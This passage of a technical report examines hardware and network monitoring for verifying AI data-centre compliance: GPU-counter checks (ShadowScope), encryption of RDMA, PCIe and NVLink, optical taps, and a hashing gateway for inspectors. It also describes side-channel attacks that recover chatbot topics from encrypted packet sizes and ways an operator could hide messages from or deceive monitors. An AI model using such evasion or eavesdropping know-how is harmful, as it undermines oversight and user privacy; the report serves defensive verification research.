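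The alternative is a retimer, a chip in the middle of a link that reconstructs a weakened signal and sends out a clean copy. A retimer also briefly holds the data as bits, and its maker could add a port that exposes them. Several companies make retimers, and nacicankaya expected the first models for 224 Gb/s links to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Standard models don't expose the bits, so this approach still needs a manufacturer's help, though not necessarily NVIDIA's.

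Current retimers add about 60 ns each, and those for 224 Gb/s links will probably add more because they have to process the signal more heavily. Data between two GPUs in an NVL72 rack cross two copper links, one to the switch and one from it, so retimers on both would add at least 120 ns. Suppose a model has 80 layers and its GPUs exchange activations twice in each:

80 × 2 × 120 ns ≈ 19 µs per token.

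If eight GPUs made each exchange in a ring, in 14 sequential steps, the total would be about 270 µs. For a model that takes 10 milliseconds per token, these delays amount to 0.2% and 2.7% of that time. The latency doesn't look prohibitive, though nacicankaya calls it significant and an operator competing on speed might agree.

The number of links is a bigger obstacle. If each lane carries 200 Gb/s, a fabric with a capacity of 260 terabytes a second has about 10,400 lanes, counting each direction separately. Full coverage would require a retimer channel on every lane, in a rack that NVIDIA designed without room for them. The hardware also spreads data over many lanes, so a retimer on a single lane would copy only fragments. The switch output avoids this problem because the switch combines the fragments internally.

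Neither kind of tap could store everything. A sample of one part in 10,000 would still be 26 gigabytes a second per rack, which a fast network card could carry away. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes NVLink encryption as covering the whole rack. If the operator turns it on, a retimer would copy data that nobody can read without the keys.

nacicankaya expects either method to be costly and complex, and to need at least a year of development before manufacturing can start. Until then, an inspector would have to rely more on taps at the edge of the building and on the storage network.

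### Monitors in or beside the accelerator

A monitor at the accelerator itself could cover both NVLink and the PCIe bus. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a group of proposals for doing this with a secure processor that checks the data entering and leaving the accelerator package. Baker and colleagues count FlexHEGs among the jointly vetted network taps they propose for inspections. They think some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

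The secure processor would have to be very fast. A Rubin GPU can send 14.4 Tb/s over NVLink in each direction, 144 times the speed of the link on which Heer and colleagues tested their payload inspector. The secure processor would probably have to check samples or short digital fingerprints instead of every byte. It also couldn't observe calculations that stay inside the package.

Baker and colleagues treat security features within the AI chip as a separate option. A chip with these features could log its own activity for confidential analysis, which they think would offer the most transparency of any method they consider. But operators might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

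#### ShadowScope

A GPU already contains counters that record how many instructions it executes and how often it reads and writes memory. Engineers use them to speed up programs. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowScope*, use them to check whether a GPU is running the program it is supposed to run. A neural network typically runs as a series of small GPU programs, often one per layer, and ShadowScope checks each one separately:

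1. During a trusted run, it records how the counters change in each GPU program. These recordings become the references.
2. Developers insert a tiny marker program before and after each program they want to check. The marker performs an unusual memory operation, which produces a spike in one of the counters. It can also encode the size of the input, so that ShadowScope picks the right reference.
3. In later runs, a thread on the host repeatedly reads the counters through NVIDIA's profiling software.
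4. ShadowScope cuts the readings at the markers and compares each segment with its reference. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match.
5. It raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

Almusaddar and colleagues measured this version on two real GPUs, a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060. For each test program they recorded 100 reference runs, 100 normal runs and 100 runs under attack. The table gives the averages.

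| Attack | GPU | Test programs | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input overruns a buffer and redirects the program to the attacker's code | V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% |
| Attacker makes a neural network skip layers | V100 | 4 | 95% | 2% |
| Rapid memory accesses meant to flip nearby bits (Rowhammer) | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% |
| Memory accesses meant to slow other programs down | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% |

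Some individual results are weaker than the averages. For one sorting program, ShadowScope detected 87% of the buffer attacks and raised false alarms in 25% of normal runs. The program finishes so quickly that the software collected fewer than 20 readings. Other programs on the same GPU also distort the counts. With a second program running, the similarity between normal runs of an image-recognition network fell from 0.98 to 0.90. Almusaddar and colleagues say this may cause more false alarms, but they didn't measure how many.

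Even the 2% rate would be a problem for a chatbot. If a model generates a token every 7.5 milliseconds and each token counts as one run, ShadowScope would raise

133 × 0.02 ≈ 2.7 false alarms a second.

The tests also used small, regular programs. The four neural networks were image classifiers, not language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the amount of work each GPU does changes with every batch, so such a model might need a very large set of references or looser matching.

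ShadowScope also depends on the host. Almusaddar and colleagues assume that the attacker acts within the GPU and can't alter the counters or the readings. An intruder who controls the host could falsify the readings or stop the thread that collects them. The profiling software can monitor only programs that share its GPU context, so whoever runs the job must cooperate. Cloud operators often disable access to the counters because one tenant can use them to spy on another.

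#### The simulated hardware version

Almusaddar and colleagues designed ShadowScope+ so that monitoring would not depend on the host. It adds counters to each of the GPU's processors and a validator circuit elsewhere on the chip. At the end of each short time window, the processors send their counts to the validator, which adds them up and compares the totals with expected values. If the difference is too large, the validator stops the program and notifies the host.

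No one has built ShadowScope+. Almusaddar and colleagues tested it in a simulator, on a model of the GTX 480, a GPU from 2010 with 15 processors. It slowed programs by 4.6% on average, with a range from 0.4% to 9.2%. The programs included the two neural networks, one of which had the largest slowdown. Using design software, the researchers estimated that the new circuits would increase the chip's area by 0.03% and its dynamic power by 0.28%.

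Most of the slowdown comes from moving counts and reference data over connections that the GPU's programs also use. A current Rubin GPU has 224 processors, so neither the 4.6% nor the area estimate can be carried over to it. In the simulated attacks, the counts differed clearly from the reference, and the validator detected when a network skipped a layer. But Almusaddar and colleagues report no false alarm rate for this version, so it is hard to judge whether the faster sampling fixes the software's main weakness.

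Both versions check what the GPU does rather than what it sends. They could detect an intruder who replaces a layer of a model, but not someone who gives the correct program a forbidden prompt or dataset. The references must also come from a trustworthy source, because if an operator under inspection recorded them, ShadowScope would accept whatever program the operator had chosen.

#### Trusting the maker

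Existing GPUs can't gain new circuits, so a monitor like ShadowScope+ would cover only future generations, and older chips would remain in use alongside them for years. The chip designer would also have to agree to include the monitor. Its area overhead is only 0.03%, but the designer would have to develop and test it and accept the risk that a false alarm stops a customer's job.

An operator who already trusts NVIDIA or Google with its models takes on little extra risk by using a monitor from the same company, but an inspector from a rival country has no such trust. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the design and scanning finished chips to check that their layout matches it, but they list this check as an unsolved problem.

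An inspector could compare several measurements of the same traffic. GPU counters can cover NVLink, and their totals should match those from the NVLink switches. But NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the switches, so deliberate falsification could affect both counts. A retimer from another manufacturer would provide a count that NVIDIA doesn't control, even if encryption made the contents unreadable.

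## What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Suppose a prefill server has processed a confidential document and sends the KV cache to a decode server by GPUDirect RDMA. TLS and IPsec, the usual ways to encrypt network traffic, normally rely on host software handling the data. GPUDirect RDMA bypasses that software, so the cache crosses the network unencrypted unless other equipment encrypts it. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) points out that a passive tap, a rogue switch or another tenant could copy it. The cache consists of numbers rather than text, but the model calculated them from the document, so someone with a copy of the model could use them to test guesses about the document.

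### Encrypting RDMA in the card

Inavolu and Hasan move the encryption to a DPU. The host passes its RDMA requests to the DPU over PCIe. The DPU copies the data into its own memory, builds the packets in software, and encrypts them in a dedicated circuit just before they leave the port. Software on the DPU also sets up the encryption, so the keys can stay out of the host's reach. In their presentation, Inavolu and Hasan promise line-rate encryption but give no measurements, and building the packets in software is probably slower than encrypting them. The prototype also copies data from host memory, so it doesn't yet cover the GPUDirect transfer in the example.

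MACsec mainly protects the link from one port to the next, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*. In that arrangement, each switch decrypts the packet and encrypts it again for the next link, so a rogue switch can read traffic that a tap on the fibre cannot. IPsec and PSP, a newer protocol that Google developed for its data centres, can encrypt traffic all the way from one network card to another.

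Current network cards have circuits for encryption. NVIDIA claims that its SuperNICs encrypt with IPsec and PSP at up to 800 Gb/s, whereas older methods often struggle beyond 100 Gb/s. A partner quoted in Broadcom's announcement of its 800 Gb/s Thor Ultra card describes the card's PSP encryption as line-rate. These are manufacturers' claims, but they are plausible because a circuit can encrypt data in a pipeline.

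Hardware without such circuits is far slower. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, a programmable switch had to send each packet through its pipeline ten times for every 16 bytes of payload. A 128-byte payload took 80 passes, and the switch reached only 1.9 Gb/s. A full 4,096-byte RDMA payload would take 2,560. Encrypting in the switch also leaves the cable between the server and the switch unprotected.

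A card that can encrypt traffic doesn't protect it if the operator leaves encryption off. In April 2026, nacicankaya judged that most of the computing power behind frontier AI still ran on unencrypted internal networks.

### Ultra Ethernet's group keys

A training job may connect thousands of cards, and a separate key for every pair would take up a lot of memory. Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI networks published in June 2025, has an optional security layer that uses group keys instead. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), the operator assigns a set of cards to a "secure domain", and a management program gives them all the same secret key. The cards encrypt packets with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering. They can use the domain key directly or calculate a separate key for each sender from the domain key and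 the sender's address.

Each packet carries a 16-byte tamper check and an 8-byte counter, which together increase the size of a large packet by about 0.6%. The cards also have to change keys regularly, because the cipher becomes less secure as more packets use the same key. The recommended limit is between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on the assumptions. A card that sends 12 million large packets a second would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in 34 minutes. Cards can calculate new keys automatically from the domain key and the packet counter.

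This design makes the management program the natural place to keep keys for a monitor. Anyone with the domain key can calculate the senders' keys and decrypt all the traffic in the domain. But a key that decrypts packets can also be used to forge valid ones, so the operator would have to trust an inspector who holds it not to inject traffic. Sharing only one sender's key would limit the damage, because the inspector couldn't derive the domain key from it.

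The operator also chooses which parts of a packet to encrypt. Readable headers help engineers and monitors in the network, but they reveal more to an eavesdropper.

### PCIe and confidential computing

Encryption that starts at the network card leaves the data readable on the PCIe bus and inside the card. Confidential computing extends the protection to the processors by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory and keys even the machine's administrator can't read.

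1. The server's main processor starts a virtual machine inside a TEE.
2. The virtual machine uses attestation, through a protocol called SPDM, to check the GPU's identity and firmware.
3. If the report is acceptable, the two sides agree on session keys, and the GPU closes its protected memory to the rest of the server.
4. Data cross the PCIe bus in encrypted form, and the GPU decrypts them inside its package.

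On Hopper GPUs, the last step is slow. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, so software on the CPU encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area, called a bounce buffer, for the GPU to read. nacicankaya describes the loss of throughput as measurable but gives no figure. The slowdown should hardly matter for a 4 KB prompt but could matter for the weights of a large model or a 23.5 GB KV cache.

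Blackwell GPUs introduced a faster method that combines two PCIe standards, TDISP and IDE. TDISP lets the virtual machine admit an attested device to its protected area, and IDE encrypts the PCIe traffic in hardware, so no bounce buffer is needed. Both the GPU and the main processor should support these standards. According to nacicankaya, the widely sold B200 lacks native TDISP support, and only the later B300 has the newer version of PCIe that includes it.

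GPUDirect RDMA is harder still, because the network card has to read GPU memory that is now closed to other devices, so the card would also need to pass attestation and join the protected area. NVIDIA's datasheet for the ConnectX-9 lists SPDM attestation, and ServeTheHome reports the same for Broadcom's Thor Ultra. nacicankaya expected encrypted RDMA with little overhead to require Rubin hardware at the earliest. Several cloud companies now run Rubin racks, but this doesn't show that their customers have turned the encryption on.

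The table summarises the state of each link in late 2026.

| Link | Protection | Availability | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to gateway | TLS | Standard | Small for text |
| Server to server (RDMA) | MACsec, IPsec, PSP or Ultra Ethernet's group keys | In current high-end cards, but often unused | Close to none, according to manufacturers |
| Main processor to GPU (PCIe) | Encrypted bounce buffers, or IDE with TDISP | Bounce buffers on Hopper; IDE with TDISP on B300 and later, with a suitable main processor | Noticeable for large transfers with bounce buffers, low with IDE |
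| GPU to GPU (scale-up) | NVLink encryption | On NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks | Unclear |

NVIDIA is unusual in encrypting the scale-up fabric, the links between accelerators. According to nacicankaya, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and the chips of Cerebras and Groq leave these links unencrypted. In a presentation on scale-up Ethernet, Broadcom (2026) lists encryption among the features each accelerator designer can choose.

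### When encryption shuts out the monitor

Encryption gives customers who distrust a data centre's operator the protection they want, but it also stops the operator's monitors from reading the traffic, including monitors meant to catch intruders.

How much a monitor can read depends on where the encryption starts. If the network card encrypts the traffic, a monitor on the card can still read each packet before it is encrypted, but switches and taps get only ciphertext. Bedrock, the switch-based protection for RDMA, reads queue pair numbers and memory addresses, so it would stop working if the encryption covered them. If the data are encrypted before they reach the card, and the card doesn't have the keys, a DPU can't read them either.

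The simplest way to monitor encrypted traffic is to inspect the data on the DPU or network card before it is encrypted. This requires the customer to trust the operator with readable data, and both depend on the card's manufacturer. If the card joins the customer's protected area through TDISP, the customer can at least check the card's firmware before sending it data.

Operators could also keep the session keys for a later audit. Outside a TEE, as nacicankaya notes, the server's host typically holds these keys, so the operator can store them and decrypt recorded traffic when an inspector asks. This exposes much less than continuous inspection because the inspector can ask for only a few sessions. But the inspector has to trust the host to save every key, and an operator could claim to have lost the one the inspector needs. An agreement would therefore have to treat a missing key as a violation.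 Anyone who stole the stored keys could also use them to decrypt months of recorded traffic.

Saved keys don't help if the traffic comes from a TEE that creates short-lived keys and never releases them, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover those keys afterwards. nacicankaya suggests that an active tap between the two ends could instead negotiate separate keys with each, though this would add complexity and probably some delay. Both ends would have to accept the tap as a legitimate partner, because attestation is partly meant to expose this kind of interception.

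Alternatively, the inspector can run inside the TEE. A guard model or logging program there reads the plaintext and releases only a verdict or a summary. The customer can use attestation to confirm that the program is the one both sides agreed on. Neither side has to trust the operator's administrators, but both must trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys authenticate the attestation. A rival state may refuse to trust that manufacturer.

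nacicankaya would rather leave the links inside the building unencrypted and treat the data centre and the inspector's computers as one protected zone. Taps at the edge could then detect an operator who sends customers' data out. However, an employee who reads prompts on a screen inside the building sends nothing past the tap. A TEE can prevent this kind of abuse, and a tap can't.

### What an encrypted chat reveals

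Encryption normally leaves the endpoints, the timing and the amount of data visible. TLS hides the text of a message but barely changes its length:

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + a constant.

A chatbot that sends each token in a separate encrypted message reveals the length of every token, in order. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

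In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For every response, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the pauses between them, then used this data to train classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions. They held back a fifth of the versions from training to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wording.

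Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if the classifier finds every target without a false alarm and about 50% if it guesses. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Message sizes were usually enough for a high score, while timing alone gave an average of about 70%. Scores were 82 to 84% on Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens per message, and 71 to 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

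McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well an eavesdropper could detect the topic if only one conversation in 10,000 were about it. For 17 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. For eight of these models, they projected that the eavesdropper could find half of the target conversations with the same precision.

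These projections are less certain than they look. For four other models, the projected precision at 50% detection is just 10.5%. One false alarm would produce this figure if the test set contained a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343. One false alarm in 2,343 is about 4.3 in 10,000, and the eavesdropper would find half of the single target:

0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10.5%.

A projected precision of 100% would then mean only that the classifier made no mistakes in about 2,300 conversations, which is too few to rule out several mistakes in 10,000. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the study, also cautions that the volume and variety of the test data limit these estimates. However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and a government or internet provider could watch the same user over many conversations.

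Later studies have tried to recover more than one topic. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified the topics of medical and legal conversations with about 90% accuracy, then tried to recover the conversations themselves. Their attacker uses the same application as the victim to collect example conversations and the traffic they produce. A language model then writes and repeatedly revises text to resemble the closest examples and fit the victim's packet sizes. On average, Zhang and colleagues recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation. They counted an attempt as successful if the text was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so the attack often recovers the gist rather than the exact words. It works best on specialised applications, where the attacker knows roughly what people ask.

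Methods that speed up a model can also reveal information. In speculative decoding, a faster method guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together, so the number of tokens released at each step depends on how predictable the text is. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the summary of a study in which an observer used this pattern to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% across four decoding schemes when the models' output was fairly predictable. With more random output, it fell to 24% for one scheme, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

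### Defences and their cost

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, and the table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which was both easy to attack and hard to protect.

| Defence | Classifier's score before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
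| Inserting fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in groups protected most of the other models much better. At the speeds Siavashi and colleagues measured for Blink, the first token would wait 30 to 120 ms for the next four. Fake packets don't delay the text, and the network at the edge of a data centre can easily carry the extra traffic. Tripling the estimated 0.77 Gb/s from a block of 256 GPUs gives only 2.3 Gb/s.

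Several companies adopted the first defence after McDonald and Bar Or warned them in June 2025. OpenAI added a field of random text to its streamed responses, Microsoft copied the idea for Azure, and Mistral introduced something similar. xAI also deployed a fix, while other providers declined or never replied. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, but it is judging its own product, and the classifier still scored 92.9%. That score comes from a balanced test, so it is a poor guide to how many false alarms the classifier would raise when the topic is rare.

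Random text hides sizes but not timing, and research on website privacy suggests that this is a weakness. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes how attackers used packet timing to break a defence that made packets the same size, and used size and direction to break another that added random delays.

A stronger method is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) dismisses this as impractical because it more than doubles the bandwidth. That objection is weaker for text chats, where a 250-byte message every 10 ms takes up only 200 kilobits a second per user. The server would also have to keep sending packets after the answer ended to hide its length, and delay tokens from a fast model to keep to the schedule.

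### Metadata as evidence for a monitor

The traffic patterns that expose a user can also help a monitor check what a data centre is running without reading any prompts. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to ten open models. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy using only the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets. Accuracy was 92% with 20 candidate models. The classifier could also distinguish two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, because further training had changed how one of them answered.

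The most useful clue was how the server grouped its response into bursts of packets. An inspector could look for a change in this pattern as a sign that an operator had replaced the declared model. But the pattern depends on the whole serving system, so a harmless software update might change it too.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded 2,838 runs in which several AI agents worked together on a task. The classifier correctly identified which of ten kinds of task the agents were doing about 85% of the time, and 67 to 78% of the time when it had only one agent's traffic. When the agents coordinated in a different way from those in the training data, accuracy fell to 52%.

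The conditions favoured the observer. The classifier chose from a fixed list of models, so it could not report an unknown one. Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed that the observer knows where each interaction begins and ends, and they recorded the traffic before it crossed the internet. A monitor in the data centre would have similarly clean timing, but the load from other users could change the speed of each response. Rewording the prompts lowered model identification accuracy from 93% to 70%.

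Companies could use the same methods to find AI agents that employees run without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that a system called AgentPrint recognised agents from encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1. But the company needs a capture point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability and doesn't identify the program or employee responsible.

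Inside the cluster, the sizes of encrypted transfers can indicate how large a model is. An observer who counts 448 MB from each of eight accelerators in a ring all-reduce can work backwards to the size of the gradient:

448 MB × 8 / (2 × 7) = 256 MB.

The gradient-size formula from Avesani and colleagues gives an estimate of about 128 million parameters for the model if each number takes two bytes, or 64 million if it takes four. The estimate is too low if the operator has split the model across accelerators, because the ring then carries only part of the gradient. *LLMPrism*'s method of reconstructing training jobs from flow records should also work on encrypted traffic, provided the endpoints stay visible.

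This evidence is weaker when the operator wants to deceive the monitor, because the operator controls the software that determines the size and timing of transmissions. Doubling a chat service's traffic to disguise it would take few extra resources, but doubling the gradient traffic on a busy scale-out network would slow the training run.

A monitor's records can threaten users' privacy. A log of message sizes and times at the edge contains no readable text, but anyone who obtains it could run the attacks that McDonald and Bar Or describe on every conversation in it. If hourly totals for each server are enough, the monitor can discard the individual sizes and times, which removes most of the information these attacks depend on.

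## Optical taps and traffic records for an outside inspector

Traffic records are harder to use when an outsider has to rely on them. An inspector checking compliance with an international agreement can't trust the operator's hosts or DPUs, and the operator suspects that the inspector wants its model weights, code and customers' data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, says an ideal scheme would demonstrate compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

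Such a scheme doesn't have to be perfect. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that a state breaking an agreement wants to go on looking compliant. It then has to escape detection every time, while the inspector needs to catch it only once. Cheating stops paying when

probability of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain.

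Taps and records can make detection more likely, but the consequences of exposure depend on how other states would respond. In the April 2026 research note, published under the name nacicankaya, the same author calculates how much light a tap needs and what the tap would cost.

### The light budget of a passive tap

The simplest passive tap is a pair of glass fibres fused together so that a little of the light crosses from the live link to the monitor's fibre. It contains no electronics, and both sides can inspect the joint with a microscope.

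A link works only if enough light arrives. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), which add up along the link. If a splitter passes a fraction *f* of the light to the live link, the loss is

−10 × log₁₀(*f*).

A 90/10 split therefore weakens the signal on the live link by 0.46 dB, and a 95/5 split by 0.22 dB. A good splitter adds up to 0.2 dB of further loss, and the two splices joining it to the fibre add 0.05 dB each.

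The table applies nacicankaya's component losses to a 400 Gb/s link over 500 metres of single-mode fibre, which has a core so narrow that light can take only one path. The link has four connectors because the cable runs through two patch panels. The allowance for this type of link falls to 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect more light than the standard assumes.

| Source of loss | With a 90/10 split | With a 95/5 split |
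|---|---|---|
| Fibre, 0.5 km at 0.4 dB/km | 0.20 dB | 0.20 dB |
| Four connectors at 0.35 dB | 1.40 dB | 1.40 dB |
| Light diverted to the monitor | 0.46 dB | 0.22 dB |
| Waste in the splitter | 0.20 dB | 0.20 dB |
| Two splices | 0.10 dB | 0.10 dB |
| Total | 2.36 dB | 2.12 dB |
| Left of the 2.7 dB allowance | 0.34 dB | 0.58 dB |

The link would still work, but with a small calculated margin. nacicankaya treats a margin below 0.5 dB as infeasible, 0.5 to 1.5 dB as marginal and anything higher as feasible. By this standard, the 90/10 split is infeasible and the 95/5 split is marginal. The note, however, rates both splits as feasible on single-mode links between units. The example is unfavourable because it uses the full 500 metres and the lower allowance. Removing the patch panels would eliminate two connectors and save 0.7 dB, but both splits would then be only marginal. Transceivers (the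 devices that convert electrical signals to light and back) with a larger allowance would solve the problem.

Real links can also be weaker than the standard suggests. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that the light reaching receivers varies widely, and lasers dim with age. nacicankaya expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to cause measurably more failures across a large fleet, and a brief interruption on one link can disrupt a training job that depends on every link.

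A 95/5 split takes less light from the live link than a 90/10 split but gives the monitor only half as much. A typical transmitter emits 1 to 2 milliwatts per lane, so the monitor gets 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts from a 90/10 split and 0.05 to 0.1 from a 95/5 split. A good simple receiver needs about 0.11 milliwatts. More sensitive detectors, already mass-produced for long-distance links, need about 0.06. The next generation of links signals twice as fast, and the best published simple receiver for that speed needs 0.33 milliwatts, more than either split provides. The monitor would then probably need an optical amplifier.

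### Fibres that resist tapping

Many short links inside a block of servers use multimode fibre, which has a wider core that lets light take several paths. It works with cheap lasers, but the signal loses 3 dB per kilometre and the links tolerate little extra loss. According to nacicankaya, a tap can divert only 5% of the light to the monitor (a 95/5 split), and only if the cable runs directly between the two devices. The monitor can't easily boost this faint copy, because no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength these links use.

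In Google's TPU pods, light travels in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelength, so a tap would need an extra component, a circulator, to separate the two signals. Circulators lose a lot of light, and the pod's optical switches already use up much of the loss a link can tolerate. Splitters do not work on copper links.

Operators could replace the fibre and transceivers at one level of the network with types that are easier to tap. According to nacicankaya, this would add about 0.1% to the cost of a data centre if specified at purchase and about 1% as a later upgrade. In Google's pods, it would also double the number of optical switches unless newer, faster links compensated. Other operators may end up with easier-to-tap fibre anyway, since the industry is moving towards single-mode fibre at every level.

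### What the taps would cost

The table gives nacicankaya's estimates from April 2026. They cover only the hardware, not the guards, cameras and inspections needed to stop an operator from routing traffic around the taps.

| Placement | What the taps would record | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Hashes of all traffic | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Hashes of all traffic | 0.3–0.5% in the main text, 0.6–0.75% in the appendix |
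| Optical links between accelerators | Random samples | 0.2–1.5%, depending on the level |

The figure for the edge is the most robust. It assumes a data centre with 200,000 GPUs and a hundred times the traffic that the note's model of a chat service predicts, or 60 Tb/s. About 300 transceivers at $450 and 150 FPGAs at $5,000 would handle it:

300 × $450 + 150 × $5,000 = $885,000.

xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size, cost about $9.3 billion.

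The two estimates for storage probably describe different cases. The appendix's higher figure seems to include the cost of new single-mode transceivers, although the appendix presents it as the cost for a network that already has single-mode links. Without them, the parts listed for a $12 million block of 256 GPUs are $15,000 to $30,000 of FPGAs and $20,000 to $30,000 of optics, or 0.3–0.5% of the block's cost. Adding the $40,000 that the appendix gives for the transceivers brings the total to 0.6–0.8%.

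The estimate for a worldwide rollout has a larger discrepancy. nacicankaya starts from the equivalent of 15 million H100 GPUs, or 58,600 blocks, each with one optical switch for sampling traffic between accelerators. But the total in the note is 390,600 switches, which matches the 100 million GPUs expected by 2027. Manufacturers produced about 10,000 such switches in 2023, and forecasts put production above 50,000 by 2029. At 50,000 a year, making 58,600 switches would take just over a year, and making 390,600 would take almost eight. nacicankaya therefore recommends starting at the edge, adding the storage network within about a year, and phasing in taps between accelerators over several years.

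### The Secure Gateway Device

A passive tap copies traffic but can't change it, so an operator could hide messages in details that the record leaves out. At the edge of the data centre, where traffic is light and small delays matter less, an active tap can remove those details. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference) describes such a tap, called the Secure Gateway Device. The device sits just inside the point where the operator decrypts users' requests, and handles each packet as follows.

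1. **Capture:** the gateway receives the packet and holds it in a buffer.
2. **Normalising headers:** it overwrites the header fields that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. It keeps about 200 bytes of information on each connection so that replies still reach the right program.
3. **Normalising timing:** it releases packets on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them carry much less information.
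4. **Hashing:** a processor calculates a hash of the contents of a group of packets. Anyone with the same data can calculate the same 32-byte hash, but nobody can feasibly reverse it or find other data that produces it.
5. **Delivery:** only the hashes go to the inspector, over a separate fibre. The operator keeps the original data.

The inspector can later pick a hash and ask for the data it was computed from. If the operator has changed a single byte, the data's hash won't match the original.

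In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo Design, an engineering firm that works on these devices, points out that "hashing all network traffic" could mean hashing whole packets, only their contents, or the files that software reassembles from them. This choice determines whether an honest operator can answer a challenge. Operators rarely store packet headers, and they can't reproduce a hash that covers headers they no longer have. Cankaya and colleagues therefore hash only the contents.

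The new header values have to be random, because an attacker who can predict them may be able to hijack a connection. But if one side chose the values, it could use them to send hidden messages. The two sides therefore generate them with a digital coin flip. Each side's device commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can control the result. The devices prepare these numbers in advance to avoid delaying packets.

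The fixed schedule causes a delay. In one estimate, Cankaya and colleagues assume a 10-millisecond buffer, which would make an answer start slightly later without slowing the tokens that follow.

#### How each side checks the other's processor

The inspector supplies the hash processor, which handles all the operator's traffic in readable form. The operator can't see inside this processor but can check everything it sends. A passive splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of the output, which it verifies by recalculating the hashes from its own data.

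The processor could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes or in subtle changes to the light. So the hashes first go through the operator's own device, which turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again on a regular schedule. The inspector needs to know that this device doesn't alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the hash processor. Splitters around the gateway let both sides confirm that it uses the agreed random numbers.

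With this arrangement, the two sides don't have to trust the same chip. Cankaya considers such shared trust almost impossible to achieve between rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor by altering the chemical composition of a few transistors, a change that is nearly undetectable even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

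#### Guessing the text behind a hash

Hashes can leak secrets if they cover too little text. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which token matched each recorded hash.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much text a hash must cover to prevent someone from guessing it. A chip made for Bitcoin mining can try about 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, a sequence of *n* tokens has 1,000ⁿ possibilities. Seven tokens give 10²¹, more than the chip can try in a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens per message or covering 100 packets with each hash. Guessing the contents of 100 packets would be infeasible.

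#### Storing the originals

The operator has to keep every byte the hashes cover for as long as the agreement requires. For 100,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, with 200 bytes per token, a year of output comes to

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,260 petabytes.

The recorded traffic would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. Cankaya and colleagues price these at €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Most of the traffic is repetitive packaging around each token, so compression would greatly reduce the storage needed. The inspector would need 200 petabytes to store one hash per packet, but only 2 petabytes to store one per 100 packets.

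The privacy of the data on the drives may be a bigger obstacle than the drives themselves. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't retain any prompts, and an inspection agreement would require them to break that promise or get an exemption. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting customers with small amounts of data. Very many customers would then have to cooperate to hide a large violation.

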